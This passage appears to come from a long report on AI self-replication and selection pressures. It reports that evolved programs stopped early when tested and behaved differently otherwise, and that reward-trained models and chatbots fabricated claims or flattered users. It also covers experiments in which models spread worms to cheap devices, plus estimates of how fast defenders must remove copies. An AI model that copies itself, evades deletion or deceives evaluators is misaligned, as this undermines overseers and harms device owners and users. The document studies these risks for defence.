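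In Harris's model, fitness can fall over time, even towards zero, because a successful program may design poor successors. A program's long-run share of the population depends on how well its descendants do over many generations. Harris proves that fitness will approach the highest reachable level if it has an upper bound and every program has at least some minimum chance of starting a line of faithful copies of itself. If deceiving human evaluators adds to fitness on top of real ability, the population evolves towards both deception and ability. The model leaves out communication between AIs, and its programs can't adjust their designs in response to each other or to people.

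The marketing firm is a much simpler case. Its script makes exact copies, and its agents change their notes rather than their whole design, so the older mathematics describes it fairly well.

### The reproduction number

B's share can rise while the total number of copies falls, and some harms depend on the total. Suppose some agents have installed themselves on unmonitored servers. Their reproduction number is the average number of new copies each copy makes before an administrator deletes it or its server shuts down.

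If each copy makes 0.8 new copies on average, a hundred copies leave 80, which leave 64, and after twenty generations about one remains. A single escaped copy starts a line that averages 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + ... = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 copies in total, counting the first. *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* (Arinaminpathy and McLean, 2009) uses the same formula for disease outbreaks. A reproduction number of 0.1 gives an average outbreak of 1.1 cases, and 0.9 gives ten.

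Suppose ten new copies escape in every generation. The population grows from 10 to 18, then to 24.4, and eventually settles at 50, because 0.8 × 50 + 10 = 50. Every individual line still dies out, but new escapes replace the copies that are lost. If the number of escapes grows by 10% per generation, perhaps because the product is selling well and a fixed fraction of installations escape, the population grows without limit. It ends up growing by 10% per generation too, and stays at about 3.7 times the current number of new escapes, even though the copies have not become better at spreading and the administrators still delete them just as effectively.

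Epidemiologists call this pattern "stuttering chains". Each chain of infection dies out, and another starts when a new animal or patient brings the disease in. *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity from the Size Distribution* lists monkeypox, Nipah virus and drug-resistant infections in some hospitals as examples.

Chance matters a lot when there are few copies. According to *Modeling spillover dynamics*, the probability that a line dies out despite a reproduction number R above one is 1/R^n if it starts with n individuals who mix evenly with everyone else. With R at 1.5, a line with one founder dies out two times in three, but a line with ten founders dies out less than 2% of the time. Even when R is below one, random swings can look like the start of an epidemic. An investigator who can count only a dozen copies could easily misjudge whether R is above or below one.

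A continuing supply is also dangerous because every arrival is another chance to evolve. Arinaminpathy and McLean simulated a virus that repeatedly reaches humans from animals and needs three adaptations before it can keep spreading between people. In one version, the first two adaptations barely help, so the reproduction number goes from 0 to 0.1, stays there, and then jumps to 2. In an example run, 6,173 introductions failed before one took off, and only 0.16% of the outbreaks exceeded two cases, so there was almost no warning. When the reproduction number instead passed through 0.9 on the way, large outbreaks that died out on their own gave some warning.

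Arinaminpathy and McLean's model also suggests that a record of failures offers little reassurance. If each introduction has a 0.7% chance of taking off, there is about an even chance that a hundred in a row will fail. With ten arrivals per generation, that rate would produce a success roughly every fourteen generations. They conclude that no number of failures proves a pathogen incapable of adapting.

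These models assume that individuals spread independently of one another and that there are always new hosts, but neither assumption is safe for AI agents. A cloud provider that revokes one stolen password may delete every copy at once, and a single script may start ten thousand. Servers cost money, so growth can stop well before every available machine is in use. The reproduction number also leaves out how long each copy takes to make.

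Copies are also not independent when they help each other reproduce. Testing each type alone can then give the wrong result, as it did in one of the first experiments on evolution in software.

### Evolution among simple programs

In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), Ray describes the first results from Tierra, a world of self-copying programs. Tierra started with a single ancestor, an 80-instruction program that Ray had written to help debug the simulator and that only copied itself. Its descendants filled a memory that held 60,000 instructions. When the memory was 80% full, a routine called the reaper began to delete programs, starting mostly with the oldest and those that made the most errors.

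The first parasites came from small changes. Each program found its own beginning, end and copying routine by searching for short marker patterns. A random one-bit error could turn the marker for the copying routine into the marker for the end of the program. The program would then measure its length as 45 instructions instead of 80 and produce a 45-instruction offspring with no copying routine.

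That offspring could not reproduce alone in the memory, so a test in isolation would have given it a reproduction number of zero. Among its longer relatives, it ran their copying routine and multiplied quickly because it had less to copy. Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions, which took less than an hour on the laptop Ray used. Some 79-instruction programs later proved resistant, and at least one parasite evolved a way around the resistance. There were also parasites of these parasites. When a parasite ran their copying routine, they took over its processor and made it copy them instead.

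Ray ran this on a simulated computer, partly because he feared creating viruses that would keep changing and be hard to eradicate. He also doubted that evolution would get far in the machine code of real computers, because almost any random change breaks it, so he gave Tierra a small instruction set that tolerates random changes better.

*Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026) suggests that real machine code is less of an obstacle than Ray thought. The experiment used the instruction set of the Z80, a real microprocessor, but ran it on an emulator in which a stray memory address wraps around instead of reaching anything outside. It started with 524,288 programs of 32 random bytes each, in 32 groups with a different algebra problem for each group. In every round, each program had a 1 in 64 chance of a random change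 to one of its bytes. The emulator joined pairs of programs end to end, ran them as one, and split the result back into two. If the code happened to copy the first half over the second, the first program had reproduced.

Passing the algebra test raised a program's chance of running with its partner from 30% to as much as 100%. The earliest replicators needed all 32 bytes to copy themselves, so as they spread, the number of solved problems fell. A later type used the chip's built-in instruction for copying a block of memory. It could replicate with as few as four bytes, which left room for algebra, and it took over. When Cicala and colleagues disabled that instruction and all but one of its closest relatives, replicators that used the remaining one evolved instead, though much more slowly.

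Cicala and colleagues penalised long calculations during the test by lowering a program's chance of running as it used more steps. In a minority of simulations, programs evolved to stop early during the test and carry on normally when paired with another program. They could do this because one of the processor's registers (its small built-in stores) nearly always held a nonzero number during the test and always held zero during pairing. The programs were only 32 bytes long, too simple to intend to deceive anyone. The behaviour spread because stopping early avoided the penalty and the register let the code act differently in the two situations.

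How easily replicators arise depends on the programming language. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues used 64-byte programs in a very simple language, with no test for them to pass. Stable replicators appeared within 16,000 rounds in 40% of a thousand runs. None appeared in SUBLEQ, another minimal language, where the shortest known handwritten replicators are considerably longer.

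Random sampling can find replicators faster than interaction between programs does. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, returned to the 64-byte system with a detector that could recognise a replicator before it took over. Interacting programs produced their first replicator after about 5 million tested programs on average, while drawing programs at random, with half their bytes set to working instructions, took only 450,000. Interaction did let replicators spread. When Knierim and colleagues limited how programs could build up longer pieces of code by copying, replicators still appeared but no longer took over. In this system, then, whether a rare program spread depended on the rules of its environment.

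Those surroundings strongly favored self-replication. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) notes that replicators in such systems copy only their own description, while the rules of the simulated world supply the machinery that turns it into a working program. To spread by itself, an AI agent would have to move its files, find a server, pay for it or break in, start the new copy and avoid deletion. Researchers have begun to measure how many of these steps language models can manage. The 32-byte programs also had a million rounds in which to evolve, which would take more than 19,000 years at one round every Friday.

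Agents that rewrite their own notes have an advantage here over programs that depend on random changes to their bytes. Changing a sentence in an agent's instructions seldom breaks the agent, and a language model can choose changes that look likely to help. The Friday script does the copying at the marketing firm, much as the Z80's block-copy instruction did most of the copying for the 32-byte programs.

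## How capable must a model be to copy itself and spread?

Without something like the Friday script, an agent would have to do every step of replication itself, from finding a computer to keeping the new copy running. Some steps are much harder than others, and an agent that can't do one of them can still spread if a person, a script or a careless manufacturer does it instead.

People have already done the copying for one fairly weak model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. In 2025, some users posted prompts online that recreated a chatbot persona, and others pasted them into new conversations. GPT-4o could write text that led some people to do this, though it could hardly have installed a model on a server by itself. The prompts were only a few paragraphs of instructions, but the marketing firm's agents inherit much the same kind of instructions.

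### The 2025 tests

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published RepliBench, which tests the skills a model would need to replicate without human help. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues divided replication into four parts: obtaining resources, getting the model's weights out of the developer's systems, copying them onto new hardware, and staying there for a long time. They tested five frontier models on 86 tasks in 20 families.

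The models did well on many of the component tasks. They could rent servers and write programs that spread, but they struggled with the identity checks that some services require and couldn't reliably set up copies that would last. Black and colleagues concluded that none of the five models was yet a credible threat, though the models were improving rapidly. AISI thought a replicating agent could be anything from a persistent spam bot to a source of costly cyberattacks, and that the damage might be hard to reverse.

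The strongest of the five, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 families. That is a low threshold, since a model that succeeds in only 6.7% of attempts has an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten. If a replicator had to get through four steps in a row at that success rate, with one try at each, it would succeed about once in 50,000 times. With ten tries at each step, its chance would be one in 16. Its chance therefore depends heavily on whether anybody notices the failures and stops it from trying again.

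Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai set an easier task and got a more alarming result. In their first experiment, two open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) made running copies of themselves in 50% and 90% of trials. Both had around 70 billion parameters, and neither was among the strongest models of the time. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, a critique on an internet forum, pointed out some statistical gaps and noted that the copies ran on a separate filesystem. A model can make such a copy without paying for a server, passing an identity check or hiding from anyone.

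Pan and colleagues then tested 32 AI systems, and 11 of them copied themselves. Some of the 11 used models with 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer.

The British and Chinese results are compatible. Pan and colleagues showed that fairly small models could start a second copy of themselves when they had access to the files and hardware. RepliBench also covered the steps before and after that, and the best models of early 2025 still failed at some of them. Whether AI "can self-replicate" therefore depends on how much of the work someone else has already done.

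Later experiments combined more of the steps. In May 2026 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, reported that AI agents could copy themselves between deliberately vulnerable test computers. *Import AI 467* (Clark, 2026) describes a prototype virus from researchers in Canada and Britain that runs open-weight models on the computers it reaches.

The model that spreads most easily may be the weakest one that can still copy itself, because stronger models tend to be larger and harder to move. Security experts argued in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would create a lot of suspicious traffic. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that some frontier models may have more than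 5 trillion parameters. At half a byte per parameter, a model that size would take up 2,500 gigabytes, and a home connection that uploads 20 megabits per second would need more than eleven days to send it. The same connection could send a model with 8 billion parameters, which takes up 4 gigabytes, in under half an hour.

### Small models on cheap hardware

In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested how weak a self-replicating model could be. They asked whether small open-weight models could spread across cheap internet-connected devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. They ran several experiments with different models in different roles, so the results are easy to mix up.

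One experiment tested whether Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, could get another small model, Llama3.1-8B, running on nine types of hardware, including a hobbyist's circuit board, an Apple computer and a PC with a powerful graphics card. It succeeded on eight. This is a fair test because each machine has its own processor, drivers and memory limits, and the first attempt to run a language model usually ends in an error message. A conventional computer worm carries fixed instructions and fails on machines its author didn't plan for, whereas a language model can read the error and try something else.

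In another experiment, Zhou and Freeman bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each. Each box has only 4 gigabytes of memory, too little for Gemma4-26B, a Google model with 26 billion parameters, so they split the model across all 15. It produced 0.39 tokens (word fragments) per second, or about 34,000 a day. Cheap consumer devices can therefore run a fairly capable model, though very slowly. The researchers split the model themselves, so the experiment is no evidence that a model could set this up on its own.

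In the experiment closest to replication, Zhou and Freeman planted a worm on one of eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices inside a firewalled network. An AI model then had to find the other machines, copy the worm to them and set up a working Llama3.1-8B on each. GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model they tested that completed every step. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a detailed account of the study on a Chinese financial news site. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps separately but made mistakes when doing them in sequence.

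| Experiment | Who did the work | Model they set up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine types of hardware | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama3.1-8B | Ran on eight |
| Fifteen TV boxes | The researchers | Gemma4-26B | Ran at 0.39 tokens per second |
| Eight imitation devices | GLM-5.2 | Llama3.1-8B | All eight in four of five trials |

In none of the three did the model that did the work make a copy of itself.

Zhou and Freeman also estimated how fast small models have been improving. If the trend continues, they expect a model with 30 billion parameters or fewer to match GLM-5.2 on this task by the end of 2026, though they call the date a rough estimate. They think small self-copying models may be possible soon afterwards. The test is simplified, so a small model could match GLM-5.2 on it and still fail to spread on a real network. They had seen no AI replicator operating entirely outside human control.

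### What the critics said

The study's stated simplifications were large. The imitation devices required no login, so Zhou and Freeman treat the result as an upper limit on success in the real world. The devices were also too small to run GLM-5.2, so the model directing the spread ran on a separate server. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), which follows the debate after publication, includes both points.

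Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system and head of the software company CIQ, wrote that the experiments showed no self-replication, no hacking and no agency. He objected that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, the programs had explicit instructions to spread, and the researchers had left the target machines open on purpose. He thought the researchers had set up the test to succeed and the results still didn't support their headline. The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Brandon Vigliarolo of *The Register* raised similar objections. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, was more sympathetic and took the study as a reminder to watch for capability thresholds.

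Kurtzer is right about self-replication, and it matters where the controlling model runs. Zhou and Freeman warn that a replicator on household devices would be hard to stop because nobody could switch it off centrally. In their test network, however, shutting down the server running GLM-5.2 would have stopped the spread, because the eight copies of Llama3.1-8B could answer questions but weren't directing anything. To keep spreading without a central server, the controlling model has to fit on the devices it spreads to, so the forecast for small models matters a great deal.

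The complaint about open devices is also fair, but it matters less for this kind of hardware. Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices), infected more than two million devices, mostly off-brand TV boxes (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*). Breaking into badly secured devices may not require AI, judging by the record of ordinary computer worms. An experiment on unsecured devices is unrealistic as a test of a bank's servers, but much less so as a test of a $55 box that never receives a security update.

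The objection that the programs were told to spread seems the weakest. It would be a good reply to the claim that models want to escape, but a criminal could give the same order, and so could a firm that wanted more copies of its sales agent. Selection also doesn't require a wish to spread, as Cicala and colleagues showed with 32-byte programs.

### How many copies would defenders have to remove?

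Zhou and Freeman expect the number of copies to double every few days. They estimate that preparing new devices takes 28 to 51 hours with Qwen3.5-9B and 71 to 150 hours with Gemma4-26B, according to *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026), a summary by the security company Red Code.

Suppose the doubling time is three days. Without any removals, the population then grows by a factor of 2^(1/3), or about 1.26, every day. If defenders remove a fraction r of all copies each day, growth stops when

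1.26 × (1 − r) = 1

so r must be about 0.21. Defenders have to remove 21% of the copies every day just to keep the number steady, which is the same as holding the reproduction number at one.

The required rate depends heavily on speed. The table assumes that every copy immediately starts preparing another, and that preparation takes up nearly all the time needed to make a copy, so the population doubles in about the time one preparation takes.

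| Preparation time per copy | Doubling time | Daily removals needed to stop growth |
|---|---|---|
| 28 hours | 1.2 days | 45% |
| 51 hours | 2.1 days | 28% |
| 71 hours | 3.0 days | 21% |
| 150 hours | 6.3 days | 10% |

Removing copies more slowly than they multiply delays their spread by less than one might hope. With no removals, a single copy that doubled every three days would become two million in 63 days. If defenders removed 10% of the copies a day, reaching two million would take 115 days. If they removed 25% a day, the population would instead halve about every twelve days.

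These percentages count all copies, including those that nobody has found. If defenders can see only half of the copies at any time, they must remove 41% of the visible ones every day. Stopping half of all new copies with better passwords or network filters would lower the necessary removal rate from 21% to about 12%.

A slow replicator gives defenders some good opportunities to stop it. It has to send large files between devices that seldom exchange anything, so internet providers could detect the transfers and cut off the infected devices. Red Code also suggests watching for consumer devices that run heavy computations for hours, and setting out decoys to catch the worm's files. But somebody has to do this every day, and the owners may not know that anything is wrong, since most people don't inspect devices like their television box.

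Such a population would also have little computing power. Stanciuc reported that a network as large as Kimwolf would match only about 40 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If each copy of Gemma4-26B needed 15 boxes, two million boxes would hold about 133,000 copies, all running very slowly. That limits what the copies could do by reasoning, but it does much less to limit the harm they could cause by being present in a great many homes.

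### Copying without evolution

Perfect copies can fill a network without evolving, because selection requires heritable differences. RepliBench and the Fudan experiments tested whether a model could copy itself or carry out parts of that process, but not whether some inherited variants would spread further than others.

Anthropic's study came closest to showing a heritable difference that matters for spread. Zhou and Freeman let Qwen3.5-9B leave notes for later copies working on the set-up task, without changing the model's weights. The first of six generations succeeded about 45% of the time. Later generations, which inherited notes from earlier ones, succeeded 61% to 84% of the time, 华尔街见闻 reported.

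Lo and Zhao call this kind of inherited learning Lamarckian. The improvement came from what each generation added to its notes, and agents with better notes didn't need to crowd out agents with worse ones. This improvement belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation. The 84% is a success rate for setting up software, measured separately from the test with eight imitation devices, so it doesn't show that agents with better notes would spread faster.

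Suppose an escaped agent makes an average of 1.5 attempts to copy itself before someone removes it, and each attempt can fail only at set-up. At a 45% success rate it leaves 0.68 new copies on average, so its line dies out. At 61% it leaves 0.92, and the line still dies out, but more slowly. At 84% it leaves 1.26, and the population grows. If notes passed down in a text file raised the success rate from 45% to 84% over a few generations, the same weights would go from harmless to a growing nuisance. A developer who tested the model without the notes would have measured only the 45% success rate.

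Qwen3.5-9B benefited more from its own notes than from advice from Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model. Zhou and Freeman found no measurable improvement when they let it consult Opus. 华尔街见闻 suggests that the small model often didn't know what to ask. This is one pair of models on one task, so it doesn't establish that experience generally matters more than ability. It does show that access to a capable model doesn't always make a model better at replicating itself.

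The next experiment would test whether agents' notes affect how well they spread. Researchers could start two groups of agents with identical weights but different notes, have them compete for the same limited set of machines, and count each group's copies after several generations. If one group reliably took over, and its notes still differed from the other group's, that would be selection on a heritable trait in self-copying language-model agents.

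### METR's more capable replicator

METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) describes a far stronger replicator. In its scenario, AI agents that no human controls earn money, buy computing hardware and run more copies of themselves on it. They might start with email fraud, and METR estimated that agents with 5% of the market in business email scams would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. To avoid a shutdown, the agents could spread across many hidden clusters of computers. METR thought the authorities would struggle to find most of these clusters if the agents were about as capable as humans. It found no decisive barrier to a large population of such agents.

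METR nevertheless gave rogue replication lower priority than other threats, and there is a reasonable case for doing so. An agent that can run a criminal business, set up shell companies and outwit investigators could already do a lot of damage under a person's direction, and might well be able to automate parts of AI research. Tests for those abilities should identify such an agent before it has to survive on its own. Developers made a similar choice when they replaced their replication thresholds with thresholds for research or deception.

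The argument applies only to replicators that need to be that capable. METR's agents have to pay for their hardware, so they need a steady income, which requires competence at many things. A worm on television boxes steals electricity and computing power from the boxes' owners. It only has to be good at getting in, setting itself up and avoiding notice, and poor security makes the first and third much easier. We would therefore learn almost nothing about such a worm from a test of research skill.

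### How far below the thresholds?

Making a running copy, with the files at hand and a machine to put them on, takes far less ability than reaching any of the thresholds in the main frontier safety policies. No common scale covers both setting up a model on a television box and breaking into a hardened browser, so the gap can't be measured exactly, but comparing the models involved gives a rough idea of it. The largest frontier models may have more than 500 times as many parameters as Qwen3.5-9B, which managed the set-up task on eight of nine types of hardware. Pan and colleagues had models with 14 billion parameters copying themselves in early 2025, about a year and a half before Astra became the first model to reach OpenAI's Critical level.

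Spreading from machine to machine takes more capability. Even with every device left open, the small models that Zhou and Freeman tested couldn't complete the sequence of steps, though GLM-5.2 could. They forecast that around the end of 2026, a small model running on a few hundred dollars' worth of hardware will be able to spread through an unprotected network. Such a model could still be weak overall, because following a long series of routine steps without losing track is a different ability from designing a weapon or finding an unknown flaw in Chrome.

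A replicator that has to break into well-defended computers, such as those of banks and cloud providers, needs much the same skills that OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds measure, so those thresholds would probably catch it. The same goes for METR's agents and their hidden clusters. Capability thresholds therefore guard fairly well against replicators that have to overcome strong defences, but poorly against those that live on undefended computers.

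## What do reward loops select for?

Developers copy whichever version of an AI system scores best, so most systems can spread without copying themselves. This kind of reward loop can spread a trait that nobody asked for.

### From a score to a trait

Suppose a company wants its chatbot to give better advice. The chatbot writes two answers to each of many questions, and a person picks the better answer in each pair. The company trains the chatbot to write more answers like the winners, then repeats the process with the new version.

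Suppose also that 10% of the answers flatter the user, and that people pick a flattering answer over a plain one 55% of the time. Pairs in which both answers flatter, or neither does, leave the proportion unchanged. In mixed pairs, flattery wins slightly more often than it loses. If p is the share of flattering answers, and training reproduces the mix of winners exactly, the share after one more round is

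p + 0.1 × p × (1 − p)

It rises from 10% to 10.9% in the first round and passes 50% in round 23.

Pooling votes speeds this up. If 20 people vote independently on each pair, each with the same 55% leaning toward flattery, the flattering answer wins about 67% of mixed pairs. Flattery then passes 50% in round 7. The raters might never notice so slight a preference in themselves, but it still changes the chatbot.

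*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes a step that companies often add. They train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers raters will prefer, and then train the chatbot to score well with it. If raters tend to like answers that agree with them, the reward model learns to score agreement highly, and the chatbot learns to agree even with users who are wrong, which is called sycophancy. As in Soubki and colleagues' experiments, the trait only has to accompany high scores to be selected, whether or not it causes them.

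### Moloch's Bargain

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training language models to win over an audience also makes them less honest. They used two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and three writing tasks: sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news stories. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the source material. For each of 1,024 products, candidates or stories, a model wrote two versions, and 20 people simulated by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini chose between them. The sales pitches competed only on wording, not price.

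El and Zou trained each model in two ways. Rejection fine-tuning taught the model to imitate the version that most of the audience preferred. Text feedback did the same and also taught it to predict what each audience member thought of the two versions. The trained models then competed against the untrained ones on 1,024 new items per task, and GPT-4o checked the messages for problems.

The table compares each gain with the change in the rate of false claims in the same run. The gain is the trained model's share of wins minus 50%, in percentage points. The rate of false claims is the percentage of messages that GPT-4o flagged for misrepresentation (in sales) or disinformation (in the other two tasks).

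| Task | Model | Training | Gain | False claims before | False claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | 0.1 | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| Sales | Qwen | Text feedback | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | 6.3 | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| Sales | Llama | Text feedback | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | 2.4 | 5.7% | 7.0% |
| Elections | Qwen | Text feedback | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
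| Elections | Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | 4.2 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections | Llama | Text feedback | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | 5.4 | 1.7% | 4.0% |
| Social media | Qwen | Text feedback | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | 2.8 | 7.8% | 6.6% |
| Social media | Llama | Text feedback | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims rose in ten of the twelve runs and fell in Llama's two social media runs. Populist language in campaign statements rose by 1.4 to 3.3 percentage points in all four election runs. Encouragement of unsafe or illegal acts in social media posts also rose in every run but stayed below 2%.

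The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look neater than it is because it combines figures from different runs. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but in the run with that gain, the rise was only 5.7%. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain with Qwen's harms. Only the social media figures, a 7.5% gain and a 188.6% rise in disinformation, come from a single run. The relative figures also don't show how rare the problems were. Deceptive marketing rose from about 23 to 27 flagged pitches out of 1,024, which is hardly alarming, but disinformation rose from about 17 to 49 flagged posts, which is much harder to dismiss.

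The largest relative rise in sales misrepresentation, 57%, came in a run where Qwen won almost no extra customers, so the false claims can't have helped sales much. El and Zou compared the trained models with untrained ones, so the increase could come from the audience's choices, from fine-tuning itself, or from both. Training another model on randomly chosen pitches would show how much each contributes.

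The disinformation check was also narrow, because it would have missed false claims without numbers. It flagged posts with numbers that weren't in the source article, such as one that put the death toll of a bombing at 80 when the article said at least 78.

### How far to trust a simulated audience

The simulated people were based on short character sketches, including one of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou repeated the experiments with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models still won, and on average misrepresentation in sales rose by 18% and populism by 19%, but election disinformation didn't change and unsafe encouragement fell by about 6%. The increases in sales misrepresentation and populism therefore look fairly solid, while the other results depend on the audience.

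El and Zou also tested one of the trained Llama models on real people, who preferred its pitches to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), close to the 55.9% in simulation. But only 38 people made those choices, and they were asked which pitch made them more likely to buy. The result shows that the simulated customers' taste resembles real taste, but not that false claims won anybody over. Real customers can also return a product or leave a bad review, and El and Zou accept that real users might punish fabrications.

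When El and Zou tried to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, OpenAI rejected the election job as unsafe but allowed the sales and social media jobs. OpenAI therefore already blocks some fine-tuning because of what the model is being trained to do, regardless of its capabilities.

No direct replication or rebuttal seems to exist so far. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) is the closest later test. It used records of criminal trials from 1674 to 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. A small model played the prosecutor and had three turns to persuade a simulated juror to convict, using a fixed list of evidence. The reward was almost entirely the change in the juror's belief. The fixed list made invented facts easier to identify than in a sales pitch.

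Against a sceptical juror, who began with a 10% belief in guilt, the prosecutor invented about one claim per trial at the start of training and more than six after 100 steps. Wei and colleagues found that false information, pressure on the juror and logical arguments were all among the tactics most closely associated with a change of mind, and the reward didn't distinguish between them. The models also got worse during training at recognising their own inventions as false, so some of the fabrication was probably error rather than deliberate deceit. The same model played the juror and counted the fabrications, which is a weakness, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large increase.

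They also tested several remedies. Telling the models which tactics were forbidden helped at first, but the effect faded as training continued. Teaching them to detect fabrications brought their accuracy close to perfect but hardly changed their behavior. Subtracting points for each forbidden tactic cut the use of those tactics by more than half, but also made the models less persuasive. Combining the penalty with written guidance and examples of honest persuasion from a stronger model worked best. The remedy that worked therefore changed what the reward loop selected for, and testing whether a model could tell truth from invention would have been a poor way to predict its behavior.

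### The GPT-4o update

A reward loop caused problems in ChatGPT in April 2025. On 24 April, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

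OpenAI trains its chatbots with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and altered how the model used memory and recent data, among other changes. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it thought these changes had together weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked like an improvement when staff tested it alone. OpenAI didn't say how much of the problem came from the buttons.

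Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's automated tests of mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. The safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI then tried the update on a small number of users and released it because they liked it. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, adds that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns, but lost the argument when the trial showed that users kept coming back.

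The trial was a poor check because it measured nearly the same thing as the new reward. OpenAI used users' approval to help train the update and then to decide whether to release it. If people tend to approve of flattery, a larger trial would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had noticed a problem, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. It began restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about 24 hours later. In its first statement, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised that behavioural problems could block a launch even when the metrics were good. It also planned to give more weight to testers' impressions and let volunteers try some updates early. Experts told Fortune (2025) that sycophancy was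 a problem across the industry and had no easy fix.

The New York Times also identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, nine of whom were hospitalized and three of whom died (The Decoder, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*). The April update should not be blamed for all of these cases. It was live for less than a week, and OpenAI's leaders were already receiving strange emails about users' conversations in March (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*). Restoring the previous version removed the worst of the flattery, but that version had come out of much the same process.

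### Fifteen versions of a Meta chatbot

OpenAI was trying to make a helpful assistant and accidentally made an assistant that flattered users, whereas Meta made engagement the goal. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger.

After releasing a version, Meta collected conversations with it and paid annotators to pick the more engaging of two replies. It trained reward models on their choices, and trained other models to predict what users would do, such as whether they would reply within ten minutes. These models helped Meta choose training examples and train the next version. Each new version started from Meta's general-purpose Llama 3.1 again, so the main thing carried over between versions was training data. Meta then compared the new version with the current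 one on live users for a week.

Seven of the eight versions tested after the public launch in July 2024 raised engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much they used them. With the exception, version 12, use per active user fell by 2.9%, even though the reward model trained on user conversations rated it higher than its predecessor 70.7% of the time, compared with the usual 50% to 65%. Version 12 had learned to score well with the reward model rather than to appeal to people. Meta now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning.

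The share of replies with emojis also jumped in versions 11 and 12. Version 11 raised use per active user by 18.2%, and Meta curbed the emojis only after version 12, when engagement had dropped. Nie and colleagues call the process self-correcting. That's fair for faults that put users off or that Meta measures, but a trait that harms people while keeping them talking would score well in the weekly comparison. Meta does run safety checks on every version, but the main response measures that Nie and colleagues list, which include refusals, preachiness and formatting, don't cover flattery or emotional dependence.

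Most of the model's scores on standard benchmarks held steady or rose between versions 2 and 7, but version 7 still scored lower than the ordinary Llama model of the same size on all eight benchmarks in Meta's comparison. On a hard mathematics benchmark, it scored 50.5%, compared with 68.0% for the ordinary model. A capability threshold would therefore classify the more engaging model as the safer of the two.

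### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In the two chatbot cases, people trained each new version. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead let coding agents write their own successors. The language model in each agent stayed fixed, and the agents changed only the program around it, which contains their instructions, tools and working methods.

The system starts with one agent and produces one new agent per round. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores on a coding benchmark and few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark run, proposes an improvement and edits a copy of its program. If the new agent works and can still edit code, it joins the archive with its own score. Low-scoring agents stay in the archive and can still become parents, because a poor agent occasionally has excellent descendants. Performance dropped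 twice along the line that led to the best agent.

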